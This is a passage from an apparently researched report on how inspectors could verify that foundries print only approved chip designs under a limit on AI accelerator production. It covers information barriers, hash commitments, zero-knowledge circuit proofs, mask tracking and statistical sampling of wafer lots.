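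Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under the convention, so companies can evidently tolerate foreign inspectors. But states have apparently never requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested the most detailed rules on managed access in a real dispute. Chip inspections are also more intrusive in one respect, because the matrix units an inspector needs to examine may be the most valuable circuits on the die. A chemical company, by contrast, can cover its control panel while inspectors test for a listed substance.

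Five years of secrecy would outlast the commercial life of most accelerators, but it is less suitable for information about security weaknesses in chips that stay in use for a decade. The convention also says that the organisation isn't liable if its staff break confidentiality. A chip company would probably want a compensation fund, even if it could never prove exactly how much a leak had cost.

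### Would a review at the foundry solve the problem?

Foundries already have their customers' layouts, and mask shops often have the mask data. *ASSURE* (2020) warns that a rogue foundry employee could use the design files to work out what a chip does and steal the design. Customers accept this risk because they have no other way to get their chips made. If 200 people at a foundry can already open a file, five inspectors would increase that number by only 2.5 percent.

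But the 200 work for a company that would lose its customers if it betrayed them. Inspectors have no such business to protect, and a few of them might see the unreleased designs of every major chip company within a year. If an inspector's government wanted those designs, its courts might not punish the inspector for taking them.

Reviewing designs at the foundry would make bulk theft much harder. Inspectors would use a computer with no outside connection, leave their phones at the door and take away only a signed result. Foundry staff could operate the software so that inspectors saw only the parts of a design they had asked for. Copying a multi-gigabyte file would then require an insider's help or a serious security failure.

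A recent accusation against an engineer at Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker, shows how such rules can fail. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026), he had promised in writing not to film confidential information. Prosecutors say that he hid an action camera in a pile of snacks, entered restricted areas three times and obtained 32 images containing trade secrets. Nanya's security staff detected the alleged breach by comparing the location of wireless equipment with entry records and computer logs. Investigators searched his home two months after he left the company, and prosecutors found no evidence that he had passed anything on.

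Photographing screens is a poor way to steal a whole chip design. If a screen can show 2,000 logic gates clearly, the roughly 20 billion gates of an H100 would fill 10 million screens, though a thief could skip repeated blocks. A single matrix unit with 330,000 gates would fill only 165 screens, so an inspector with a legitimate reason to examine one could photograph all of it.

Software can also leak information about designs. Lee, Bowman and their co-authors tested federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own chip images and sends out only the changes to the model. They found that an attacker could reconstruct images from these changes. A classifier that learns to recognise accelerators from customers' layouts could create a similar risk if the trained model leaves the foundry, even if the layouts stay there. Training on artificial layouts might avoid this.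 Lee, Wilson and their co-authors did so for a simpler task, tracing the features of a smart-card chip in microscope images, and their model outperformed one trained on a limited set of real images.

Vetting could exclude people with obvious ties to a competitor, and inspectors could agree not to work for chip companies for several years. Inspectors chosen by their governments would be harder to vet. States could refuse inspectors who are nationals of rival states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, but the rivals would then have to trust somebody else's findings. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests neutral third-party verifiers and ways to share data without exposing it, such as the information barriers and cryptographic proofs that researchers have proposed for inspecting secret objects.

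Even with all these precautions, an inspector can still remember how a competitor arranged its memory or solved a timing problem. Searching inspectors as they leave can't detect this, and a later employer may not know where the idea came from. For commercial designs, a delay of a year or two removes much of the value of what an inspector remembers. Customers with security chips have better reason to object. The inspectors' government could learn of a weakness in another country's chips and keep it secret, and the weakness may remain useful for years without the customer learning that anyone has found it.

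## Could a chip's type be confirmed without revealing the design?

Inspectors can't leak a chip layout they haven't seen, and there are three known ways to confirm a fact about a secret object without showing it to them. A trusted machine can examine the object and report only the answer, the owner can commit to a description and reveal small parts of it on demand, or the owner can prove mathematically that the hidden description has a certain property. Engineers and cryptographers have tried versions of these methods on nuclear weapons and small circuits, but apparently never on the complete layout of a large chip.

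### A machine between the inspector and the layout

An information barrier is a device or procedure that examines a secret object and releases only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand. For a chip layout, it might work like this:

1. Inspectors and chip companies agree on a program, and experts from both sides read its source code.
2. The inspectors choose one of several identical computers at random for the check, and take another away to dismantle and examine.
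3. Foundry staff put the chosen computer in a shielded room with no network connection and load the layout, the extraction rules and the cell library.
4. The program measures the die, estimates its transistor count, counts the multiply-add units and looks for an HBM interface.
5. The computer displays the agreed answers and a cryptographic hash of the file.
6. Both sides watch the staff destroy the computer's storage.

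The answers themselves can reveal secrets. A competitor would like to know exactly how many multiply-add units an unreleased chip has, so it is safer to report only whether the number is above a threshold. But an inspector who could keep choosing new thresholds could halve the possible range each time and find any number up to a million with 20 answers. The thresholds therefore have to be fixed in advance.

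Scher proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies' source code, in which an AI system reviews the code and reports only findings that matter for compliance. He notes that outside inspectors would have to verify that the right review happens every time, and that the AI would have to be competent and hard to manipulate. The same applies to layouts if the program uses a neural network to recognise circuits. A customer with a copy of the network could keep changing a disguised matrix unit until the network no longer recognised it.

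### Attribute and template checks

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Radiation measurements can show that a sealed container holds a warhead, but detailed measurements also reveal how the warhead is built. In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on detectors with information barriers, which hide the detailed measurements from inspectors.

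They concentrated on attribute checks, which test an object for a short list of agreed properties. The detector determines whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low enough for weapons, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed minimum. Inspectors see only a green or red light for each property. Engineers built prototypes, but the method never came into routine use. Baker reports that inspectors working under the US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties mostly made much simpler measurements. He found no known major failures in the strongest of these treaty systems, but that record is weak evidence about information barriers.

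The program described above would also perform an attribute check. This suits unfamiliar designs because the program needs only a list of properties.

In a template check, a machine compares the object with a reference and reports only whether they match. For warheads, someone first has to establish that the reference is a real warhead, which is difficult if nobody may look inside it. This is easier for a chip that is already on sale, because a laboratory can buy one, take it apart and compare it with the reference layout.

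A template check could recognise a known accelerator that a customer had submitted under another name. In the Sophgo case, a machine could have compared the new order with the earlier Huawei layout in TSMC's archive without showing either to an outsider. A template check could also confirm that a minor revision differs from an approved design in only two metal layers. But it couldn't classify a new design that resembles none of the references.

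Both sides have to trust the computer that checks the design. The chip company worries that it secretly records the design, and the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to give a false answer. Choosing the computer at random from several helps with both concerns, because anyone who wanted to tamper with the chosen one would have to tamper with them all and risk discovery when the inspectors dismantle another.

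Layouts create an extra difficulty because the customer writes the data that the machine reads. A file of several gigabytes has plenty of room for a pattern that triggers a false answer in a rigged program. Such a file could also exploit an accidental bug to take control of the computer. One defence is to have rival countries write separate programs and accept an answer only if both agree.

Harack and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale. All parties would verify the hardware and code of a data centre, which could then analyse secret data without exposing them. They think a system that includes such a centre could verify compliance with rules on AI computing within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The centre could presumably analyse chip layouts too, but customers would have to let their files leave the foundry. For chips made in Taiwan, this might also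 require an exemption from the law on core technologies.

### Committing to a layout and opening parts of it

A designer can also hand over a hash of the layout before manufacture and reveal parts of the layout later. The hash commits the designer to the file, because nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) developed this idea for talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea could fear that the Americans would use it to choose bombing targets. Under the proposal, North Korea would hand over a single hash that committed it to the whole list, then reveal the sites one at a time as the talks progressed.

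Suppose a chip layout has four regions: matrix units (A), cache (B), memory interfaces (C) and control circuits (D).

1. The designer adds a long random number to the data for each region and calculates four hashes: hA, hB, hC and hD.
2. The designer hashes hA and hB together to get hAB, and hC and hD together to get hCD.
3. The designer hashes hAB and hCD together. The result, called the root, is all that the inspector receives before manufacture.
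4. The inspector asks to see region C. The designer hands over the data and random number for C, along with hD and hAB.
5. The inspector calculates hC, combines it with hD to get hCD, combines that with hAB, and compares the result with the root.

If the designer had moved a single shape in region C after committing, the result wouldn't match. The inspector learns nothing about the circuits in the other three regions, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data. Without the random numbers, an inspector could test a guess by hashing a standard memory interface and seeing whether the result equalled hC.

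This structure, called a Merkle tree, also works for very large files. If a file is divided into a million regions, the designer has to supply only 20 extra hashes to open one of them, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Philippe and colleagues divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points and give each point a place in the tree, although they expect only 100 to 200 sites. North Korea therefore also commits to the claim that the other points are empty. If American intelligence suspected an undeclared site, North Korea could prove whether the site was on its list. If it wasn't, inspectors would visit.

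A die has fixed edges, so it is easy to require that the tree cover all of it. But an inspector would have to choose regions at random, with nothing like a satellite photograph to suggest where a designer might have hidden something. The two sides could use a public random number generator so that neither could influence the choice. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests doing this to select missile silos that a state would then show to be empty.

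Inspecting randomly chosen regions of a layout isn't a good way to find hidden arithmetic circuits, because they can occupy so little of the chip. A chip needs about 150,000 16-bit multipliers to reach a TPP of 4,800 at 1 gigahertz. At about 640 gates each, the multipliers contain about 380 million transistors, which would cover only 4 square millimetres at the H100's average density. Adders, registers and wiring might increase the total to 10 square millimetres. If an H100-sized die is divided into 814 regions of one square millimetre and 10 of them contain these circuits, an inspector must open about 165 regions for a 90 percent chance of finding one, which would reveal a fifth of the design. Software that searches the whole layout would find the circuits far more easily, so opening regions is more useful for checking a floorplan that the designer has declared.

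Under Philippe and colleagues' scheme, a state can also reveal each site in stages, by including a hash of the more sensitive details in the basic entry. A chip designer could similarly reveal the floorplan at tape-out and the circuits a year later, when the chip is on sale and the design is less secret. The foundry would have made the chips by then, so the later disclosure would deter an established company with a reputation to lose, but not a front company that can disappear.

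Two other features of the scheme would be useful for chips. Each commitment includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state didn't prepare the commitment earlier. The state can also sign each new commitment together with a hash of the last one, which would give a chip with several revisions a history that the designer couldn't rewrite.

The scheme depends on the hash function. A designer who found two layouts with the same hash could commit to a phone processor and an accelerator at once, then reveal whichever was convenient. With a good 256-bit function, finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. Researchers have produced two different PDF documents with the same hash using SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining hash functions chosen by each side, so that the commitment holds as long as one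 of them is secure.

Hash functions and Merkle trees are widely used, but their use in treaties is still only a proposal. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes giving each warhead a cryptographic "passport" and using zero-knowledge proofs to show, without physical inspections, that a country is within its treaty limits.

### Proving what a circuit does

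A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Most work on using these proofs for circuits concerns companies that license parts of chip designs. The buyer wants to know that a circuit works before paying for it, and the seller doesn't want to show it before being paid. Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos describe this in *MPℓ◦C* as a deadlock that can arise when there is no third party both sides trust.

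One solution is Mouris and Tsoutsos's *Pythia*, which encodes the seller's netlist for a zero-knowledge proof. The buyer can choose test inputs, and the seller proves that the outputs come from the hidden circuit. But tests can miss rare behaviour. If a secret 64-bit code switches on an extra function, a buyer who tries random codes has almost no chance of finding it.

Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, cover every possible input. Their method proves that a secret circuit always gives the same outputs as a public specification, such as a simple reference design for a multiplier:

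1. The seller commits to the secret circuit.
2. The seller connects the secret circuit and the specification to the same inputs and adds a signal that turns on if their outputs differ.
3. The seller translates everything into logical statements, including the claim that the signal is on.
4. The seller derives a contradiction from these statements. The signal can therefore never be on, so the two circuits always agree.
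5. The buyer checks each step of the derivation in a committed form that hides its content.

A seller could cheat by hiding a contradiction in the secret circuit, such as a statement that a wire is both on and off. The derivation would then succeed for any specification. To prevent this, the seller must also prove that the secret statements are consistent with one another and overlap with the public ones only at the circuit's inputs and outputs. The buyer learns the size of the proof and the approximate number of gates, but not how the gates are connected.

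Shen and colleagues tested 37 small circuits on a server, with 80 gigabytes of memory for each side. A faster version of the method reveals slightly more about the structure of the proof. The times for ordinary whole-number multipliers were:

| Length of each number | Standard method | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 3 bits | 5 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 4 bits | 53 seconds | 20 seconds |
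| 5 bits | 7 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 6 bits | 69 minutes | 24 minutes |

From 3 bits up, each extra bit makes the faster version eight or nine times slower. The H100's 16-bit format requires an 11-bit multiplier, and if the trend continued, the proof for it would take one and a half to three years. The computer would probably run out of memory first, as it did on larger circuits in the tests. The proof for an 8-bit floating-point multiplier took only 27 seconds, or 11 with the faster version. AI chips also use formats this small, so a proof for some of their multipliers is already practical.

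Other kinds of proof may be feasible for larger circuits. In *ZSafe*, Liu and Parker (2026) prove that secret hardware designs are safe, which in this field usually means that a circuit can never enter a forbidden state. They tested 69 designs with up to 300,000 gates and completed 90 percent of the proofs within an hour. The largest design is close to the size of one H100 matrix unit, but the whole chip has some 67,000 times as many gates.

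### From one multiplier to a whole chip

Accelerators repeat the same circuits many times, which reduces the work of proving what they do. Shen and colleagues suggest dividing large designs into modules and proving each separately. A designer could prove what one matrix unit does, then show that the other 575 on a full H100 die are identical.

A customer with a phone processor has a harder task, because it has to prove that the chip doesn't contain many matrix units anywhere. Harack and colleagues list negative claims like this among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements. Comparing circuits with a specification only helps if everything on the die has a public specification.

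The customer could instead run the agreed counting program on the committed layout and prove in zero knowledge what the program output. Researchers have designed such proofs for a netlist's area, power consumption and clock frequency. But for 4- and 5-bit multipliers, Shen and colleagues' method took about 2,500 times as long as solving the same problem openly. If the counting program had a similar overhead, a one-hour analysis would take more than 100 days. The proof would also have to cover the extraction of the netlist from the layout, which uses rules that the foundry keeps secret.

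An information barrier can run the same program at normal speed, so it looks much closer to practical use than a zero-knowledge proof. The proof's advantage is that the customer can produce it on its own computers, which the inspector doesn't have to trust.

### A rule that software can apply

All three methods need an agreed definition of an AI chip that a program can apply. One possible rule extends the limit of 150,000 16-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle to other number formats. For each format, the program would multiply the number of multiply-adds per cycle by the bit length, then compare the highest result with a limit of 2.4 million.

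Even this rule would need to specify whether the program counts the programmable multipliers in an FPGA, the graphics circuits in a gaming chip, or a circuit that looks up products in a table instead of calculating them. A person might notice that an unfamiliar circuit looks suspicious, but a program may leave it out of the count. It would be sensible to allow a third answer, "unclear", and send those chips to human reviewers at the foundry, although this would put trade secrets at risk.

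Customers could also run a public program on their own designs and adjust them until they were just below the limit. This is acceptable if the rule measures the right thing, but it is a problem if customers find a kind of AI chip that the program overlooks.

Inspectors might therefore want to keep the rule secret. Multiparty computation makes this possible in principle, because it lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. Mouris and colleagues use it to evaluate secret circuits. But customers would be unlikely to accept a secret rule that could stop a product they had spent years developing, and they would find it difficult to appeal against the result.

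A correct answer about a file also doesn't show that the foundry will make chips from that file. The hash identifies which file the program examined, but someone still has to link that file to the masks and the finished chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists one version of this task, checking a scanned chip layout against the code that describes the design, as an open research problem.

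### Who would run the check?

Even if nobody sees the layouts, someone impartial has to maintain the rule, guard the computers and decide what happens to unclear cases.

Ilhan and colleagues favour neutral verifiers because the chip industry is so secretive. Their main concern is whether hardware can be trusted. They conclude that no single technique protects it well enough, so they would combine several and apply the strictest checks to the most critical chips. Under a production limit, a verifier could check every large die through an information barrier and have people review the few that fall near the threshold. No neutral verifier of this kind seems to exist yet.

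The case for a neutral authority is stronger if an information barrier limits what it receives to hashes and yes-or-no answers, because a dishonest employee would then have much less to steal than if the authority kept an archive of layouts. Employees could still approve a rigged program, so companies and governments would need the right to examine the machines themselves.

Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, inspectors visited research reactors before they were allowed into all of a country's nuclear facilities. A chip authority could similarly start with discontinued products, whose designs are worth less to a thief. Companies would supply layouts of some accelerators and other chips, and the authority could measure how often the program misidentified them before any customer's product depended on it.

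## How could inspectors know that the approved design is the one being printed?

A foundry could have one set of masks approved and later print with another, because masks are six-inch plates that people can move and replace, and a large foundry stores sets for many different chips. Even an honest foundry switches to new plates from time to time because masks wear out, as *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper from the American defence-industry association NDIA, points out.

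Engineers have developed checks for every step from layout to wafer, but mostly for customers who distrust the factory and are willing to compare the chip with their own design to find tampering. Under a production limit, the customer and the foundry might both profit from an unapproved accelerator, so inspectors can't rely on either to report the other. NDIA considers a direct attack on the masks unlikely because getting past routine mask inspection would take some collusion. That is a good reason to doubt that a single dishonest employee could do it, but a weak one if the foundry's managers or its government want to evade the limit.

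### From the layout to the mask data

A hash of the approved layout identifies one exact file, so it can change even when the drawing stays the same. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault (2018) explain how easily this happens in *Layout Database File Control*. A GDSII file contains its creation date, so opening it in a layout program and saving it again without edits produces a new hash. The cells can be stored in any order. One program may store a wire as a line with a width and another as a polygon, and the list of a polygon's corners can start at any corner and run in either direction.

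Engineers can compare two layouts directly with an operation called XOR, which overlays them and keeps only the areas that appear in one but not the other. If nothing is left, the layouts are the same. This takes time and expensive software, and whoever does the comparison needs both files.

Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault, who work for the software company XYALIS, propose a signature based on the geometry instead of the file:

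1. The software merges overlapping shapes on each layer and keeps only their outline.
2. It lists the corners of each outline in a fixed order, so the same drawing always gives the same list.
3. It divides each layer into windows and hashes the outlines in each window.
4. It saves the hashes together with the size and position of the windows.

The signature for a die the size of Nvidia's H100, divided into 814 windows of one square millimetre, would contain 81,400 hashes for 100 layers, or about 2.6 megabytes at 32 bytes each. An inspector could keep this signature and use it later to check a layout in any format. If a customer claims that a revision changes only two metal layers, the inspector could check whether the other layers are identical and see which windows of the two layers differ.

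According to Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault, the signature contains no sensitive information. That seems safe to assume only if each window's hash also includes a secret random number, as in the hash commitments described earlier. XYALIS has patented the scheme and wanted it to become an open standard. It's unclear whether foundries have adopted it, but an agreement could require it even if they haven't.

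The signature stops matching once the foundry begins mask data preparation, which deliberately changes the shapes. An inspector can instead have someone repeat the preparation and compare the results. Three Freescale engineers described doing this with standard checking software in an article in Design & Reuse. They applied the mask team's instructions for combining layers to their own layout, enlarged it, converted the mask data back into a layout format, and ran an XOR to find any differences between the two.

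The leftover shapes should have been only the optical corrections, which at that time were thin slivers along edges and corners. To remove these, the engineers shrank every leftover shape by a set distance and then expanded it again, so that anything still visible was a real difference. If the distance is 10 nanometres, any sliver up to 20 nanometres wide disappears, while the shape left by a missing wire 50 nanometres wide remains.

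The method depends on the corrections being much smaller than the smallest shape a designer may draw. On current masks, assist features and curved patterns would leave differences almost everywhere. The foundry could instead rerun its correction software on the approved layout while inspectors watch. Each shape's correction depends mostly on its neighbours, so rerunning the software on a few randomly chosen areas should show whether the mask data came from that layout. Another option is to simulate what the mask will print and compare the result with the layout, as foundries do to test their corrections.

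Either way, the inspectors need rules for what the foundry may add. For example, foundries put filler metal into empty areas so that each layer stays flat when they polish it. The correction recipe is also one of a foundry's most valuable secrets, so foundry staff would have to operate the software. The inspectors would choose the windows and see only whether each one matches.

### From the mask data to the mask

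Mask makers already check masks in two ways. In die-to-database inspection, a machine photographs the mask and compares the picture with an image calculated from the mask data. In die-to-die inspection, it compares two copies of the same die on one mask. An inspector needs die-to-database inspection, because two copies of the wrong chip also match each other.

An H100-sized die nearly fills the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so masks for the largest accelerators have room for only one copy of the die. The mask shop can't compare copies with each other, so it has little choice but to compare the mask with the design data. *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* describes a machine from the Japanese company Lasertec that performs both kinds of inspection and can handle single-die masks.

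The industry does all this to avoid defective chips, since every exposure repeats any flaw in the mask. *Reticle Manufacturing*, a page from KLA, a leading maker of inspection machines, says many chipmakers also inspect masks on delivery. They inspect them again during production, when haze can build up on the plate, and after each cleaning. Government inspectors could attend some of these sessions instead of asking for extra ones.

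A mask inspection machine compares a mask with whatever file the foundry loads, so a match is useful to inspectors only if they have already traced that file to the approved layout. The machine's images are also sensitive because, as NDIA notes, software can turn them back into a layout file. It would be safer for the machine to report only whether the mask matches.

EUV masks are harder to inspect. Until recently, mask makers mostly used machines with 193-nanometre light, which can't resolve the finest patterns or inspect a mask through its protective membrane. Min, Sung and colleagues tested a Lasertec machine that uses the same 13.5-nanometre light as EUV lithography (*EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography*, 2024). It improved the resolution 4.7 times and could inspect a mask through its membrane. Todoroki, Hanamoto and colleagues call these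 machines essential for approving EUV masks (*Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography*, 2024), but their paper presents Lasertec's next model and isn't a neutral assessment.

High-NA lithography will make inspection even harder. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Curvilinear Masks Push The Limits Of Inspection And Metrology*, the lithographer Harry Levinson cites an industry survey in which experts worried about printable defects smaller than 15 nanometres. A machine has to collect light at wider angles to see defects this small, but the mirror layers of an EUV mask reflect less at those angles, so the defects stand out less from the background. Electron beams give sharper images but are slow.

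These limits matter a great deal to a foundry that wants perfect chips, but they matter very little for identifying which chip is on the mask. A mask for another product would differ from the data in almost every picture, and even an older machine would show the difference. For an inspector, the main benefit of the new machines may be that they can inspect a mask through its membrane. Inspectors could then check it between production runs without removing the membrane, cleaning the plate and fitting a new membrane.

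Inspectors probably don't need to check all 70 to 100 masks in a set. A chip works only if its layers fit together, so matching the transistor layer and a few others to the approved design would be strong evidence that the whole set belongs to it. The others should include several wiring layers, because designers often change only these when they revise a chip.

### From the mask to the lithography machine

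After inspection, the mask goes into storage until the foundry needs it. Foundries track their masks carefully because exposing a wafer with the wrong one ruins it. A mask usually carries an identifier that the lithography machine reads when it loads the mask, and the factory's software records which wafers it exposed. Inspectors could compare these records with a list of approved masks and with the foundry's declared production. If a foundry declared 100 batches of a chip but its machines used the masks for 140, the inspectors would ask about the other 40.

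An identifier shows which plate is in the machine but not what pattern is on it, so inspectors would still have to examine some plates again. Other safeguards would detect other irregularities:

| Safeguard | What it would detect | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and machine records | Use of an unregistered mask, or more use than declared | Inspectors need access to factory software |
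| Linked electronic records | Changes to old entries | False entries look the same as true ones |
| Seals on mask containers | Someone opening a container | Masks in daily use can't stay sealed |
| Cameras at the mask store | Masks moving without a matching record | Footage may show trade secrets |
| Repeated mask inspection | A pattern that differs from the approved data | Takes time on scarce machines |
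| Locked lithography machines | An attempt to use an unauthorised design | A fault could stop production |

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, describes records that link manufacturing steps cryptographically, so that later changes to the records can be detected. Inspectors should compare such records with physical evidence, such as the masks in the mask store. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. In a chip factory, seals are most useful for masks that should stay where they are, including sets for discontinued products. Cameras could watch the doors of the mask store and leave out the production steps that the foundry most wants to hide.

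Aarne and Petrie suggest the strictest safeguard on the list, which is equipment that accepts only the approved design. A representative of an international body would have to authorise each machine before it could make anything else. Components would also travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.

Aarne and Petrie present the lock as a possibility and don't explain how it would work. In a factory that makes only their security processor, perhaps for years, a request to change the design would be rare and conspicuous. But a commercial foundry changes masks all the time, so its machines would need an electronic list of every approved design, and the lock would have to recognise each mask by its identifier or by some feature of its pattern.

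The Dutch company ASML makes all EUV lithography machines, so it could in principle add the same lock to each of them. The lock would not cover chips made entirely with older lithography. Foundries would worry that an error could shut down a machine that costs well over $100 million. Governments would worry about who controls the list, since that body could stop production of any advanced chip, including phone and military processors.

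None of these safeguards is enough by itself. The most valuable additional evidence comes from the wafers, because they carry the pattern the machine printed, even if the records are wrong.

### From the lithography machine to the wafer

Foundries measure wafers throughout production to catch manufacturing errors. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a US patent (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021), proposes using these measurements to detect swapped or additional masks. Software would build a three-dimensional image from the measurements and compare it with one built from the layout. This could reveal a problem while the wafers are still in the factory. But the patent doesn't prove that the method works at scale, and inspectors would depend on the foundry for the measurements.

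Inspectors can get independent evidence by choosing dies themselves and sending them to a laboratory, which takes each die apart layer by layer and compares microscope pictures with the layout. NDIA recommended this for sensitive American military chips, for example once per lot (a batch of wafers that moves through the factory together). In 2017 it estimated the cost at $100,000 to $500,000 each time, and at about $200,000 for a 5 by 5 millimetre die made at 14 nanometres. If the cost rose in proportion to area, a full comparison of an H100-sized die would cost about $6.5 million.

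The main evidence on how well such comparisons work comes from a 2023 experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They had four chips from different process generations, along with the design files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He made ten changes to each design by adding or replacing logic cells at random positions. His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

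Researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip and took thousands of pictures of its lowest layer. Their software lined up the pictures with the layout, cut out every cell, and compared it with a reference picture of the same cell type. It also looked for logic where the layout had only filler cells.

| Process | Cells | Area | Time to take the pictures | Changes found | False alarms |
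|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells and wrongly flagged 517 unchanged cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Smaller features seem to make the task harder, but the large difference between the 90- and 65-nanometre chips suggests that image quality also matters. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row. Puschner and colleagues expect better results from more advanced microscopes and better software.

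In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same pictures with a new method that missed none of the changes and reduced false alarms on three of the four chips. However, they also found that some cells with different functions look practically the same in such pictures.

All four processes are far older than those used for current accelerators, and Karadağ and colleagues conclude that chips from current processes can't be properly verified. Commercial laboratories may disagree. In 2017, when few academics had worked on anything comparable, one company told NDIA that it could reconstruct 14-nanometre designs from one to five samples. But the company was describing its own service, and 14 nanometres is no longer close to the leading edge.

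### Why a different product is easier to notice than a small alteration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between verifying that a chip matches its claimed design and verifying that the design itself has no backdoors. Even the first can be very demanding if altering a few cells is enough to defeat a security feature, because a laboratory then has to examine the entire die and explain every difference it finds.

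This would be impractical for an H100. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph a single layer of one die. If false alarms grew in proportion to the number of cells, and each of the H100's roughly 20 billion gates counted as a cell, the software would report about 5 million false alarms. Microscopes would have to become far faster, and the software far more accurate.

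Under a production limit, the laboratory only has to check whether the die is the approved product, because changing a handful of cells can't turn a phone processor into an accelerator. A chip needs about 150,000 multipliers to reach a TPP of 4,800 at 1 gigahertz, and those multipliers contain around 96 million gates.

Suppose a laboratory examines one percent of the 28-nanometre chip, an area that has about 14,700 cells and takes around 22 minutes to photograph. If the chip is genuine, the software should report three or four false alarms. If it is an entirely different product, more than 7,000 cells won't match the layout, even if half do by chance. The software could miss a few altered cells, or confuse cells that look alike, without changing the conclusion.

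The laboratory may not need an electron microscope for the first look. Two products will often differ in their dimensions or in the arrangement of their largest blocks. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an infrared camera might show those blocks without destroying the chip, although it can't show individual cells.

Related products are harder to tell apart. Two chips from the same company may share processor cores, memory circuits and interfaces, so a sample taken only from shared parts would match even if the chip was the wrong one. Inspectors should therefore sample several places across the die. The hardest case is an approved design in which someone has replaced a small part with matrix units, perhaps covering only 10 of the die's 814 square millimetres. The laboratory would have to compare the whole floorplan to be confident of finding them, though at much lower magnification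 than a search for altered cells would need.

The laboratory also needs the relevant part of the approved design's layout to compare its pictures with. Software trained on artificial layouts, like that of Lee and colleagues, could help it trace the transistors and wires in the pictures, but without the approved layout the laboratory can't decide whether the chip matches.

Hash commitments could limit how much of the design the inspectors see, because the customer could reveal only a few windows that the inspectors choose at random after collecting a die. Revealing a new one-square-millimetre window for each of 59 dies would expose about 7 percent of an H100-sized design. The customer could avoid revealing even that much by having an information barrier compare the dies with the design.

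### How many lots would inspectors have to sample?

A lot usually contains 25 wafers, and the foundry normally exposes all of them with the same masks, so one die can show which product the whole lot contains. Suppose that a foundry uses another mask set for 5 percent of its lots. The chance that n randomly chosen lots all used the approved masks is then 0.95^n. This first falls below 5 percent at 59 lots, so inspectors need to sample that many to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one lot made with the other masks.

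The number rises quickly if the foundry does this less often:

| Share of lots made with another mask set | Random lots needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The total number of lots hardly affects how many inspectors must check, as long as the total is large. If there are only 100 lots, they need to check 45 instead of 59, because each lot they check leaves fewer unexamined. At NDIA's prices, full comparisons for 59 lots would cost between $6 million and $30 million, but confirming the product should be much cheaper.

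Whether 59 lots are enough depends on how many unapproved chips the agreement can tolerate. If each wafer yields 60 accelerators, a 25-wafer lot contains 1,500. A foundry that made 1,000 lots a year and used other masks for 5 percent of them would produce 75,000 unapproved accelerators. At 1 percent it would produce 15,000, and a sample of 59 lots would have only about a 45 percent chance of including any lot printed with the other masks.

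Aarne and Petrie give a 63 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip when there are 1,000 of them and inspectors sample one in every 1,000 chips. They are addressing a different question, because they start from a number of altered chips, which could be anywhere in the production run, rather than a share of lots. In a footnote, they describe their formula as the chance that no altered chip is sampled, but it gives the chance that at least one is, which is how they use the result.

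Another mask set changes every die it prints, so inspectors can sample by lot. If they picked one die in 1,000 at random from the foundry's entire output, they would have a 78 percent chance of including a die from any given lot of 1,500. By taking one die from every lot, they would examine a third fewer dies and be certain to include every lot. If they suspect that the foundry changes masks in the middle of a lot, they can apply the same calculation to individual wafers and sample those instead.

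These figures assume that the laboratory always recognises the wrong product. If it recognised it only 90 percent of the time, inspectors would need 66 lots instead of 59. Inspectors also have to pick the dies themselves after the foundry has printed them, and keep them under seal on the way to the laboratory. The foundry could hold back the rest of the lot until the result arrives, so that no unapproved chips leave in the meantime.

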